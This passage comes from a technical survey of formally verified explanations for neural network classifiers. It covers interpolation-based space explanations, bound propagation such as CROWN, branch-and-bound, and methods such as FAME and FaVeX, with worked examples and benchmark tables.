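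The paper's second method, Twostep, is meant to leave room for the features widened later. It widens each feature only part of the way in a first pass and as far as possible in a second. If the first pass widens each feature halfway, starting with x1, the box around (0.6, 0.9) has an area of about 0.095 instead of 0.065. In tests on 12 datasets, Twostep increased coverage by up to 72.60% over Onestep and increased computation time by 55.65%.

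An interval can also miss safe values on the far side of a gap. With x1 at 0.6, the class is positive when x2 is above 0.65 or below 0.35. The definition by Izza and colleagues would allow both ranges in one explanation, but their algorithm for numerical features widens a single interval and stops at 0.65. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues also point out this mismatch in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*.

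Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests, which combine many decision trees, not on neural networks. It widened features on all but three of 38 datasets, and the average time per dataset ranged from 0.02 to 144 seconds. Trees are easier because they compare each feature with finitely many thresholds, so the algorithm can treat the ranges between thresholds as categories and needs no step size. We can therefore infer little about ReLU networks from these running times.

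### Why boxes miss relations between features

A box limits each feature separately, so it can't express conditions such as "income is at least three times the loan payment" or "x1 + x2 is above 1.25". The second condition guarantees the positive class, because h1 is then above 0.25 and h2 can't be negative. It describes a triangle with an area of 0.281, and the largest box that fits inside has half that area.

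The loss grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose a class occupies the corner of a cube where the sum of d features exceeds some limit, and the corner doesn't reach the opposite faces. The largest box inside the corner covers a fraction d!/d^d of it, which is 22% for three features and about 0.04% for ten. A user could cover more with many boxes, but would then have to read a long list to learn that the sum must exceed a limit.

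Labbaf and colleagues therefore remove the restriction on shape. They define a space explanation of class c as any formula over the features such that every input satisfying it gets class c. Sufficient feature sets, boxes, the original input on its own, and the full preimage of the class are all special cases. A formula that no input satisfies would also meet this definition, so *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* adds the requirement that at least one input satisfies it.

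Kolárik and colleagues compare the shapes on a small network with three features, each between 0 and 4, at the point (1, 1, 3). The sufficient set x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 covers a line, which has no volume. The box with x1 from 1 to 4 and x3 from 3 to 4 covers 19% of the input cube. The inequality x1 + x3 ≥ 4 covers half of the cube, and its description is no longer than the box's.

### Craig interpolation

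Labbaf and colleagues find such formulas using Craig interpolation. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, a Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and contains only variables that appear in both A and B. Program verifiers use interpolants to find facts that stay true each time a loop repeats (Rümmer, 2026, *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*).

To explain a prediction of class c, let A fix the features at their original values, and let B contain the domain, the encoded network and "not class c". A and B contradict each other because the network gives the original input class c. A contains only features, so the interpolant also contains only features and no hidden variables. The interpolant contradicts B, so no input that satisfies it can get another class. It also follows from A, so it covers the original input. It is therefore a space explanation,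 and it comes from a single unsatisfiable query.

A Farkas certificate provides the interpolant directly. It gives multipliers for the inequalities in A and B that make their weighted sum a contradiction. Adding up only the inequalities from B, with the same multipliers, gives an inequality that B implies. This inequality contains only features, because A has no hidden variables and so those in B must cancel among themselves. Its negation is an interpolant because it contradicts B and holds at the original input. If it did not hold there, the full sum would not be a contradiction.

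For (0.9, 0.5), B includes f ≤ 0 and several lower limits on h1 and h2. Different choices among these limits lead to different explanations:

| Limits used | Consequence of f ≤ 0 | Interpolant | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, h2 ≥ x1 − x2 | 2·x1 ≤ 1.25 | x1 > 0.625 | 0.375 |
| h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, h2 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1.25 | x1 + x2 > 1.25 | 0.281 |
| h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 ≤ 0.25 | x1 − x2 > 0.25 | 0.281 |

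At (0.9, 0.5), x1 is 0.9, the sum is 1.4 and the difference is 0.4, so all three interpolants hold. Each one guarantees the positive class wherever it holds.

Together they cover the whole positive class. Since each ReLU is a maximum, the score f is the largest of these four expressions:

2·x1 − 1.25, x1 + x2 − 1.25, x1 − x2 − 0.25 and −0.25

The score is positive exactly when at least one of the first three is positive, so joining the three interpolants with "or" gives the full preimage, which has an area of 33/64 (about 0.516). This works without splitting into cases because both units add to the score.

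Explaining a negative prediction, such as the one at (0.2, 0.5), takes a proof split into on and off cases. The interpolation algorithm joins the inequalities from the cases with "and". If the certificates use only the units' own constraints, the explanation is

x1 ≤ 0.625 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.25 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0.25

This is the entire negative class, or 48% of the square. But the solver may also use the domain limits on x2, as in the earlier proof for x1 ≤ 0.2. The two cases with one unit on then give x1 ≤ 0.25, which makes the third condition, x1 ≤ 0.625, redundant. The explanation "x1 ≤ 0.25" is much easier to read but covers only 25% of the square. Both formulas explain the same prediction, and the solver's proof determines which one the user gets.

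### Stronger and weaker interpolants

The same certificate can give explanations of different sizes. For the first certificate in the table, adding up the inequalities from A instead of those from B gives x1 ≥ 0.9. This is also an interpolant, as is any lower limit on x1 between 0.625 and 0.9, such as the halfway point, x1 > 0.7625. Logicians call one formula stronger than another if the first implies the second, so a stronger explanation covers fewer inputs.

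SpEXplAIn, the tool that Labbaf and colleagues developed, offers five interpolation algorithms, named "stronger", "strong", "mid", "weak" and "weaker". In the example, "strong" corresponds to x1 ≥ 0.9, "weak" to x1 > 0.625 and "mid" to a limit between the two. The interpolants from these three algorithms have the same coefficients and differ only in the constant, which helps explain why Labbaf and colleagues saw similar shapes at different strengths.

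The two extreme algorithms, "stronger" and "weaker", split the sums into separate inequalities. For the second certificate, "strong" gives x1 + x2 ≥ 1.4, while "stronger" gives x1 ≥ 0.9 and x2 ≥ 0.5, which loses the relation between the features. In tests by Labbaf and colleagues, "stronger" left every feature fixed at its original value, so it didn't widen the explanations. "Weaker" joins its parts with "or", which can cover more inputs but produces much longer formulas.

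### Generalize, Reduce and Capture

Labbaf and colleagues combine three operations. One of them, Generalize, computes an interpolant from the original input or from any existing explanation, such as a box. The result always contains the starting explanation.

Reduce removes inequalities that the guarantee doesn't need. If an explanation joins several inequalities with "and", dropping one can only enlarge the region it covers. A quick version keeps only the inequalities that the solver's proof used. Full reduction continues until no more can be dropped without losing the guarantee, much like the deletion algorithm for features.

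Capture generalizes only a few chosen features and keeps the others at their original values. It can show, for example, how age and blood pressure together affect one patient's classification. Because the other features stay fixed, the explanation again has zero volume in the full feature space. Within the chosen pair of features, however, full reduction covered a strictly larger area after Capture than after Generalize in 65% to 89% of cases, for the pairs that Labbaf and colleagues report.

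### Results on three networks

Labbaf and colleagues trained three classifiers. The first predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features and has one hidden layer of 50 units. The second assigns people to one of seven obesity levels from 15 features, with hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 units. The third recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels and has one hidden layer of 200 units. These are averages for the heart-attack network:

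| Explanation | Features not fixed to one value | Inequalities and equations | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient feature set | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Box | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Generalize ("weak") | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Generalize was the fastest method and the only one that always left every feature some room to vary, but its explanations were more than five times as long as the box explanations.

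The box results are not a fair test of the best available boxes. The code by Izza and colleagues handles tree-based models, so Labbaf and colleagues wrote their own version for networks and strictly limited the number of widening attempts. Some features may have stayed fixed for that reason. If the search instead solved Onestep's two optimisation problems for each feature, it would need at most 26 more calls after finding the feature set, and each range would be as wide as the earlier ranges allow.

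Full reduction shortened the formulas considerably, but it finished only on the heart-attack network. The table gives the number of terms (inequalities and equations) and seconds with the "strong" algorithm:

| Network | Generalize | With quick reduction | With full reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 51.0 terms, 0.04 s | 44.6 terms, 0.83 s | 3.8 terms, 16.77 s |
| Obesity | 45.8 terms, 0.30 s | 41.7 terms, 7.94 s | timeout |
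| Digits | 209.0 terms, 10.12 s | timeout | timeout |

A doctor could read an explanation with about four inequalities over 13 medical features. It took 17 seconds to produce, about 400 times as long as the original formula, but that is still acceptable for a single patient. The timeouts are less severe than they look, because Labbaf and colleagues allowed two hours for all the explanations in a dataset, which is an average of 144 seconds for each of the 50 digits. The digit formulas were the longest, averaging 67,330 terms for the "weaker" algorithm.

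### One inequality for each unit

The explanations apparently contain one inequality for each hidden unit's on or off state and one for each rival class that the predicted class must outscore. Labbaf and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, but the lengths in the table fit it. The heart-attack network has 50 hidden units and one rival class, which makes 51. The digit network has 200 units and nine rivals, which makes 209. The obesity network has 40 units and six rivals, which makes 46, and its average length is 45.8.

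If so, the unreduced explanation mostly describes the linear region around the original input. At (0.9, 0.5), it would be

x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 and x1 > 0.625

This polytope covers 15/64 of the square. OpenBox can produce the same polytope from a single run of the network, without a solver, by taking the linear region and keeping the part where the class has the highest score. Full reduction then drops the first two inequalities and leaves x1 > 0.625, which covers 24/64. In this case the solver is useful mainly for showing which inequalities can be dropped to extend the guarantee beyond one linear region.

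### Deeper networks

Labbaf and colleagues compared the running times of Generalize and VeriX on handwritten digits. When they enlarged the images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, VeriX slowed sharply because it makes one query per pixel, while Generalize was barely affected. When they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, Generalize's running time grew faster than VeriX's. They attribute this to their solver, which has no special treatment for neural networks.

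*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, which shares some authors with SpEXplAIn, addresses this weakness by giving the solver the activation pattern of the original input. One method has the solver try each unit's original state first, while still allowing the other. Another fixes the units in their original states and adds the matching inequalities to the explanation. These inequalities exclude every input at which a fixed unit would switch, so the result stays valid for the real network. In tests on networks with up to 14 hidden layers, both methods were much faster than the direct encoding, which timed out by the fourth hidden layer at the latest, with limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation.

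The paper also describes a hybrid method that searches for a slightly changed input that the network assigns to another class, and leaves unfixed only the units whose state differs between the original and changed inputs. This method was usually the fastest or second fastest.

The fixed encoding gave the largest explanations on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, although fixing units might be expected to shrink them. With the "strong" algorithm, every explanation from guided solving lay inside the one from the fixed encoding. The paper suggests this is because the region with the original pattern is large enough and its simpler constraints are easier to generalize.

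A more specific reason is the difference between strong and weak limits. At the original input (0.9, 0.5), a strong interpolant for the first unit's state could require x1 + x2 ≥ 1.4, the sum at that input. The fixed encoding adds only x1 + x2 > 1, the condition for the unit to stay on.

The result is also less impressive than it sounds, because with every unit fixed, the explanation can't extend beyond one linear region. The explanations from guided solving lay inside those from the fixed encoding, so they stayed within that region too. The polytope that OpenBox computes from one run of the network is at least as large as any of them. (The method can leave a unit unfixed if its pre-activation is almost zero, which would be a small exception.) The fixed encoding timed out on some deeper networks for digits and photographs, although a few matrix multiplications would have given the OpenBox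 polytope. The hybrid and full reduction are more promising because their explanations can cross into other regions.

### Reading and comparing the formulas

The explanations for deep networks can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues call even the formulas for the heart-attack and digit networks unreadable and propose extracting simpler objects from them.

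One of these objects is the longest line segment inside the explanation, which they estimate from random pairs of points on its surface. For one pair of features, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the segment is

cholesterol = 0.24 − 0.096·age, with age between 0.3 and 1

All points on the segment get the same class because the explanation is convex. But the segment, like the explanation that inflation was meant to improve, has no area, so very few patients lie on it. It can also suggest a relation that isn't there if the explanation is nearly round, because every direction is then about equally long. Leopardi and colleagues found nearly round explanations in four of the examples they show.

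For digits, the paper extracts the darkest image that the explanation still covers, which shows how far the pixels can fade together. This is helpful, but on its own it guarantees the class of only that one image. A user has to go back to the full formula to check a different combination of faded pixels.

Comparing explanations is also difficult. A solver can check whether one explanation contains another, but often neither contains the other. Labbaf and colleagues consistently found this when they compared boxes with interpolants for the heart-attack network. Generalizing a box always gave a larger region, but the resulting formulas had 63.5 terms on average.

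Any explanation can be measured by its volume, which Leopardi and colleagues estimated by sampling random points. In the heart-attack network, the average "weak" explanation filled 0.35% of the full 13-dimensional space but 49% of the area in two-dimensional views. A small volume doesn't mean that the ranges are narrow, since a box that allows each of 13 features 65% of its range fills only about 0.4% of the space. The two-dimensional figure leaves out restrictions that involve other features.

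The type of view matters too, because a reader who takes a projection for a guarantee will overestimate what the solver has proved. A projection shows every pair of values that the explanation covers for some choice of the other features, while a slice keeps the other features at their original values. In the example, the explanation x1 + x2 > 1.25 projects onto all values of x1 above 0.25. But at x1 = 0.3 it applies only if x2 is above 0.95, and with x2 at its original value of 0.5, x1 must be above 0.75. Labbaf and colleagues saw an extreme case with the "weaker" algorithm, whose explanations filled the projection although they didn't cover the whole feature space.

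For a single case, a slice is the safer picture, and Capture computes one directly. For a rule meant to cover many cases, a box or a fully reduced polyhedron is usually more useful than a larger region whose formula is too long for people to read. A program can use the long formula to check whether new inputs fall under an existing guarantee, since it only has to evaluate the inequalities.

### Does an interpolant give the network's reason?

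Labbaf and colleagues write that interpolation extracts a reason why the input can't change its class. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (McMillan, 2020) makes the general case for treating interpolants as explanations. McMillan argues that an explanation should be a simple proof, so that it doesn't overfit the particular case, and should use terms that suit the conclusion. A network interpolant meets the condition on terms because it refers only to features. But the definition doesn't require it to be simple, and a formula with 67,330 terms isn't. Kolárik and colleagues themselves call interpolation algorithms "blind" because the algorithms ignore the formula's purpose.

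Even a short interpolant is only one sufficient condition among many. At (0.9, 0.5), the reason for the positive class could be that x1 is high, that the sum is high or that x1 is well above x2. The network computes both h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.4, and either would be enough to exceed the threshold of 0.25. A proof that uses only h1 is correct, but it doesn't show that the prediction depended on h1. There are also infinitely many proofs in between. For any α and β from 0 to 1, the inequality

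α·(x1 + x2 − 1) + β·(x1 − x2) > 0.25

guarantees the positive class, and it holds at (0.9, 0.5) whenever α + β is above 0.625. The solver returns one of these because of the way it searches, not because the network favours it.

Some predictions leave less choice of proof. At (0.7, 0.5), both units output 0.2, and the inequality holds only if α + β is above 1.25. α and β must then both be above 0.25, so every proof has to use both units. What all the proofs share is better evidence of how the network reached its output than any single proof. A user can look for shared features by computing several explanations with different solver settings, although agreement among a few proofs doesn't show that all of them agree.

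McMillan's own method for networks looks for a few conditions on hidden units that hold for the given input and predict the network's output with high probability. In a digit network with 4,732 units in the chosen layer, an average of 3.2 conditions predicted the output "7" with 98.2% precision, but they applied to only about 12% of the images classified as 7. These explanations are far shorter than the interpolants from SpEXplAIn, but like anchors, they are statistical rules that can have exceptions.

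A relation proved for the network may also not hold in the world. Labbaf and colleagues say that some of the relations they found resemble real-world phenomena, such as a risk that rises with age and with falling blood pressure. Doctors, however, normally regard high blood pressure as the risk factor. The relation may be true given this patient's other values, or it may come from a flaw in the data or the training. The guarantee ensures only that the explainer described the network correctly, so a doctor who finds the relation implausible has good reason to question the model.

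## What the guarantees cost and how approximate bounds extend them

A guaranteed explanation can take hundreds of solver queries, and each query can take exponential time. To handle larger networks, researchers replace some exact calculations with bounds that are quicker to compute. The explanation is still guaranteed, but it may contain more features than it needs.

### Two levels of difficulty

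Deciding whether a region contains a counterexample is in NP, because a counterexample is a short certificate that can be checked by running the network. Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that the problem is also NP-hard. A construction by Stargalla and colleagues shows why. They build a network from a logical formula so that its output can be positive exactly when the formula can be satisfied, which means one region query determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

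The deletion algorithm finds a minimal sufficient set with one such query per feature. Finding a minimum set is harder. Even checking that a proposed set is sufficient is hard, because it means ruling out every possible counterexample. Questions of the form "is there a set such that every input passes?" belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is larger than NP. Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that the minimum-set problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that, as a result, no algorithm can solve it with a polynomial number of region queries under standard assumptions.

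These results concern the worst case. If every ReLU in a query is always on or always off, the query is an ordinary linear program. Bounds help by showing, with little computation, that many units can't switch.

### Intervals

Interval propagation computes a guaranteed range for each unit, layer by layer. It adds the lower and upper limits separately, swaps them when a weight is negative, and sets negative limits to zero at each ReLU.

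With x1 fixed at 0.9 and x2 free between 0 and 1 in the example network, the pre-activations x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 − x2 both range from −0.1 to 0.9, so h1 and h2 both range from 0 to 0.9. The score then lies between 0 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 and 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.25 = 1.55. These interval bounds allow either class, so they don't determine the prediction.

The true range is 0.55 to 0.65. Interval bounds do not give this range because they treat h1 and h2 as independent, although they are never both zero.

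### Triangles and linear bounds

For an undecided ReLU with pre-activation a between L and U, the graph of the function consists of two line segments. The smallest convex shape that contains them is a triangle:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ a

h ≤ U·(a − L)/(U − L)

A solver gets the same triangle when it lets the indicator variable in the big-M constraints take fractional values. A linear program can use all three of the triangle's inequalities, but solving a separate program for every bound in a large network is slow.

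CROWN, a widely used method, avoids the linear programs by keeping one lower line and one upper line for each unit. To find a lower bound on the score, it starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each unit with its lower line if the unit's coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. Once it has worked back through the first layer, only a linear function of the features is left. The minimum of this function over a box is easy to find, because it occurs with each feature at one end of its range.

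The upper line is the third inequality above. The lower line is h ≥ α·a for some α between 0 and 1. A common rule is to set α = 1 when U is larger than −L, as it is here. The lower lines are then the two inequalities from the earlier Farkas certificate, so the score is at least 0.55. For the upper bound, each unit satisfies h ≤ 0.9·(a + 0.1). The two pre-activations sum to 0.8, so h1 + h2 is at most 0.9.

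| Method | Lower bound on f | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.25 | 1.55 |
| Linear bounds | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| True range | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Linear bounds are rarely this tight in deep networks, where each layer's error passes into the next. Tightness also depends on α. With α = 0 for both units, the lower bound in the example falls back to −0.25. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes to improve the bound.

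### Splitting what the bounds leave open

The earlier proof that the class is negative for x1 ≤ 0.2 needed four cases because it used the pre-activation limits −1 and 1, which hold for the whole square. Within the smaller region, both pre-activations lie between −1 and 0.2, so the upper line becomes h ≤ (a + 1)/6. Adding the upper bounds on h1 and h2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ (2·x1 + 1)/6, which is at most about 0.233. The score is therefore at most about −0.017, which proves the class is negative without splitting into cases.

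For x1 ≤ 0.22, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.01, although the true maximum is −0.03. Branch-and-bound handles such queries. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe it as a list of unresolved subproblems that starts with the original query. For each subproblem, the verifier does the following:

1. Search for a counterexample by running the network on promising inputs, and stop if one turns up.
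2. Compute a bound. If it proves the claim, remove the subproblem from the list.
3. Otherwise pick an undecided ReLU and replace the subproblem with two, one with the unit on and one with it off.

In the example, switching the first unit off leaves only h2, which is at most 0.22, so the score is at most −0.03. With the first unit on, the upper bound is still about 0.01, so the verifier splits on the second unit. The score is then at most −0.81 if the second unit is on and at most −0.03 if it is off. No cases remain on the list, so the claim holds throughout the region.

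MILP solvers also use branch-and-bound, solving a linear program at each step. Specialised verifiers replace the linear programs with bounds like CROWN's, because a graphics card can compute many of them at once. De Palma and colleagues use a verifier that processes up to 2,000 subproblems in parallel. The number of subproblems can still grow exponentially, so in practice users set a time limit and accept "unknown" as an answer.

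### Loose bounds and needless features

Intervals and linear bounds, like the GELU encoding, are sound but not complete. A proof that the class cannot change is valid however loose the bounds are, but failing to find a proof doesn't show that the class can change.

An explainer that relies on bounds alone has to keep a feature fixed whenever the bounds are too loose to show that freeing it preserves the prediction. At (0.9, 0.5), the deletion algorithm with interval bounds tries to free x2, gets a lower bound of −0.25 and keeps x2 fixed. It returns {x1, x2}, which is sufficient but not minimal. With linear bounds, it returns {x1}. Both guarantees are valid, but the first explanation wrongly suggests that x2 mattered.

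Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, avoid needless features by combining intervals with an exact solver. Before each query of the deletion algorithm, they compute intervals for the whole network. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the feature is free and no solver call is needed. Otherwise they pass the query to a MILP solver, along with any intervals tighter than the bounds already in the encoding. Units that are always on or always off within these intervals no longer need 0/1 variables. The explanation is the same as it would be without the intervals, because the exact solver decides every query that the intervals can't.

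They compared this with the original method of Ignatiev and colleagues. The times are totals in seconds for all the explained instances:

| Dataset (instances) | Hidden layers × units | Total, original | Total, with intervals | Solver, original | Solver, with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (18) | 6 × 8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| Sonar (21) | 8 × 12 | 160.8 | 58.5 | 158.9 | 0.07 |
| Digits, 64 pixels (180) | 3 × 8 | 186.6 | 189.1 | 174.2 | 0.58 |
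| Digits, 64 pixels (180) | 6 × 12 | 3,505 | 376 | 3,490 | 0.58 |
| Digits, 784 pixels (20) | 4 × 8 | 1,456 | 2,444 | 1,441 | 0.13 |
| Digits, 784 pixels (20) | 6 × 8 | 9,171 | 2,513 | 9,152 | 0.13 |

The method saved the most time on the larger networks. On small ones, computing the intervals took more time than it saved in the solver. The clearest example is the fifth row, where total time rose by two thirds.

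By these figures, almost all the remaining time goes into work outside the solver. For the last network, that work grew from about 19 seconds to about 2,513 seconds. Gomes and colleagues call the added steps "minimal overhead", which is hard to reconcile with their table. Interval arithmetic for six layers of eight units takes only a few thousand multiplications, so most of the time probably goes into rewriting the constraints for each pixel. Faster code could reduce that time considerably.

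The recorded solver times look too small. Every feature that stays in an explanation needs at least one solver call, because interval bounds can't prove that a feature is necessary. Yet the recorded time is about 3 milliseconds per instance for Wine, Sonar and the small digits, and it doesn't grow with the size of the network. The timer may have missed some of the solver's work, so the total times are safer to use.

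### Freeing many features together

The deletion algorithm tests features one after another, and each test depends on the results so far. It's tempting to test all the features separately, in parallel, and free every one that passes. The loan model from the earlier example shows why this fails:

score = 2·collateral + income + savings − 1.5

The applicant has the value 1 for all three features and a score of 2.5. Freeing collateral alone can lower the score to 0.5, and freeing income or savings alone can lower it to 1.5. None of these changes flips the class, but freeing all three features together can, because the score can then fall to −1.5. However, if changing one feature alone can flip the class, that feature belongs to every sufficient set, so an explainer can safely fix all such features at once.

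FAME, which Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) introduced in *FAME*, frees features in batches by using the content of the linear bounds and not just a yes or no. For each rival class, CROWN gives a linear function of the features that is never below the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. At the original input, this function has some value b, which is negative if the bound is useful. Because the function is linear, each feature j can raise it by at most a fixed cost c_j, whatever the other features do. A batch is safe if

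b + (sum of c_j over the batch) ≤ 0

holds for every rival. (At exactly 0, a tie is possible.) The sum accounts for all the features in the batch moving in the worst direction together, which separate tests do not.

Finding the largest safe batch is a knapsack problem. Each rival has a budget, −b, and each freed feature uses up part of it. With only one rival, it is optimal to free the features that use the least first. In the loan model, the budget is 2.5, collateral uses 2, and income and savings use 1 each, so FAME's rule would free income and savings and leave {collateral}, which is the minimum set.

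With several rivals, the knapsack problem is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule. For each feature, the rule finds the largest share of any rival's budget that freeing it would use, then frees the feature with the smallest such share. Suppose two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20, and three features would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of those budgets. Their largest shares are 40%, 70% and 30%, so the rule frees the third feature, then the first. It then stops because freeing the second would exceed the first rival's budget. In tests, the greedy rule usually came within a few features of an exact MILP solution, and in a single round it was about 9 to 13 times as fast.

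Linear bounds get looser as the region grows. If all the pixels of an image may change at once, b can be positive, and then FAME can't free anything. It therefore computes the bounds for a region in which at most m features change at once, and frees a batch of at most m. In the next round, all the freed features may vary, together with at most m of the others. Fewer features remain unsettled, so the bounds can be tighter and may free more. When FAME can't free another batch, it tests the remaining features individually with CROWN. The result is minimal relative to CROWN, so CROWN's bounds can't free any further feature, though an exact solver might.

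### How far FAME's sets are from minimal

To measure the gap, Boumazouza and colleagues first use adversarial attacks to find features that have to stay. The others are candidates for removal, and their number is the largest possible gap. VeriX+, run with an exact verifier, then tries to remove them. The figures are average numbers of features and seconds per image:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | Candidates | FAME, then VeriX+ |
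|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 (13.9 s) | 225.1 (8.8 s) | 44.2 | 224.4 (13.7 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 (56.7 s) | 122.1 (5.6 s) | 104.1 | 113.5 (33.8 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 (56.2 s) | 332.7 (5.3 s) | 11.9 | 332.7 (9.3 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 (185.0 s) | 322.4 (7.4 s) | 219.6 | 322.4 (138.1 s) |

The sizes of FAME's sets before and after the VeriX+ step are a more informative measure of their distance to minimality than the number of candidates, which Boumazouza and colleagues use. On the convolutional digit network, VeriX+ removed about nine of 104 candidate features. On the other three networks, it removed fewer than one feature on average. FAME's sets therefore seem very close to minimal, unless VeriX+ ran out of time on some candidates.

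FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks. Its sets were smaller on three and larger on the fully connected traffic sign network, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. A set with no guarantee of minimality can be smaller than a minimal one, because minimal sets for the same input vary in size. The networks are small, and both fully connected ones have 20 hidden ReLUs.

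Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a compact residual network, with five convolutional and two linear layers, that classifies colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each of the 1,024 pixels could change by 2/255 of the brightness range. VeriX+ with an exact verifier timed out or ran out of memory. One round of FAME freed about 5.5 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image, so the repetition is essential for deep networks. The complete procedure adds a final step that can only free more pixels, yet its reported average is 241, so the two averages probably cover different images. With either average, the explanation still contains more than half of the pixels.

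### Keeping "unknown" as a separate answer

When a verifier times out on a feature, the usual algorithms put it in the explanation, next to features for which the verifier found a counterexample. The user can't tell the two apart. FaVeX, the system that De Palma and colleagues developed, can sort features into three groups:

- invariants, which the verifier proved can vary together
- counterfactuals, for which it found an input with another class
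- unknowns, for which it found neither a proof nor a counterexample in time

The unknown features also keep varying in later queries. The guarantee still holds, because a proof that lets them vary also covers the case in which they stay fixed. Counterexamples also become easier to find, since the verifier can change more features at once.

De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for a breast cancer dataset with nine features. The standard method keeps features 6, 7 and 9, but it found a counterexample only for feature 6 and timed out on the other two. With the new definition, feature 7 is unknown, and the verifier finds counterexamples for features 6, 8 and 9. The explanation grows from three features to four, but three of them now have counterexamples instead of one. Feature 8 shows a weakness of the new definition, which is that a counterfactual feature isn't always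 necessary. The standard method had proved that feature 8 could vary while feature 7 stayed fixed, so feature 8 is a counterfactual only because feature 7 may change as well.

FaVeX also speeds up the search in three ways. It starts by freeing features in batches, as VeriX+ does, but switches to single features after the first one it can't free, because long runs of features it can free are rare after that. When looking for a counterexample, it starts from the most promising input of the previous query and changes only the new feature. It also reuses branches between queries, because consecutive queries differ by only one or a few features and a split useful in one is often useful in the next.

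In the example network, the proof for x1 ≤ 0.22 went through five subproblems and ended with three: first unit off, first on and second off, and both on. A verifier can reuse these three as the starting point for proving the claim for x1 ≤ 0.23. Their bounds are −0.02, −0.02 and −0.79, so the verifier needs no new splits. Starting there is safe because the three together still include every on/off combination.

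On a network with 100 ReLUs, the average times in seconds over 100 images were:

| Method | Digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 243.4 | 688.2 | 468.2 |
| Batches only | 146.5 | 476.6 | 197.6 |
| Batches, reused branches | not used | 275.5 | 110.9 |
| The same, plus restricted counterexample search | 58.3 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| FaVeX | 48.2 | 30.5 | 13.9 |

FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as batching alone, and explanation sizes hardly differed. All the methods used the same verifier, so the speedup comes from the algorithm. The restricted search for counterexamples contributed the most.

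The largest network in the study has about 230,000 ReLUs and had been trained to be robust, which usually makes proofs easier. De Palma and colleagues explained three images from each of two datasets, with a limit of 60 seconds per query:

| Images | Type of explanation | Features kept | With a counterexample | Unknown | Hours per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 |
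| Digits | three groups | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | three groups | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 |

The standard method spent hours on each image without finding any counterexamples, so it gave no evidence that any of the kept features mattered. The new definition is faster and gives the user counterfactual pixels to inspect. For one digit, these pixels showed a recognisable change into another digit. But the sufficient set still covers more than half of a 784-pixel image, and the sample was only six images.

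Some of the techniques that worked on 100 ReLUs helped little here. Reusing branches did not consistently help, and De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many units, a split is unlikely to be useful in more than one query. Processing the pixels one by one was faster than batching alone, because most batches in a large explanation fail.

### Explaining a smaller network first

A verifier can also simplify the network instead of the query. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges units that behave similarly in the region into one unit. For each class, the merged network outputs a range that contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest score is at least as high as every other class's highest score, the fixed features are sufficient for the original network too.

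The two units of the example network illustrate this in simplified form. When x1 is fixed at 0.9 and x2 varies between 0.4 and 0.6, both units output between 0.3 and 0.5, so we can replace them with a single unit that has this range and counts twice. The score is then between 0.35 and 0.75, which proves the positive class. If x2 varies over its whole range, the merged unit outputs between 0 and 0.9 and the lower bound on the score drops to −0.25. The smaller network then fails to prove the positive class, even though the original network predicts it over the whole range.

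When a query fails, the algorithm runs the original network on the counterexample from the small network. If the class changes there as well, the feature has to stay. If not, the counterexample came from the merging, and the algorithm splits some merged units and tries again. In the worst case, it ends up with the original network. Given enough time, it reaches the same explanation as the deletion algorithm with the same verifier.

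The method cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from about 31 to 20 minutes for CIFAR-10 photographs and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. With a time limit, it produced smaller explanations because it had settled more features by the cutoff. After 100 seconds, a digit explanation had 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard method. Even a network with half the units that was never refined did better than the full one, with 286 pixels. A user who doesn't need a minimal set could stop the computation early.

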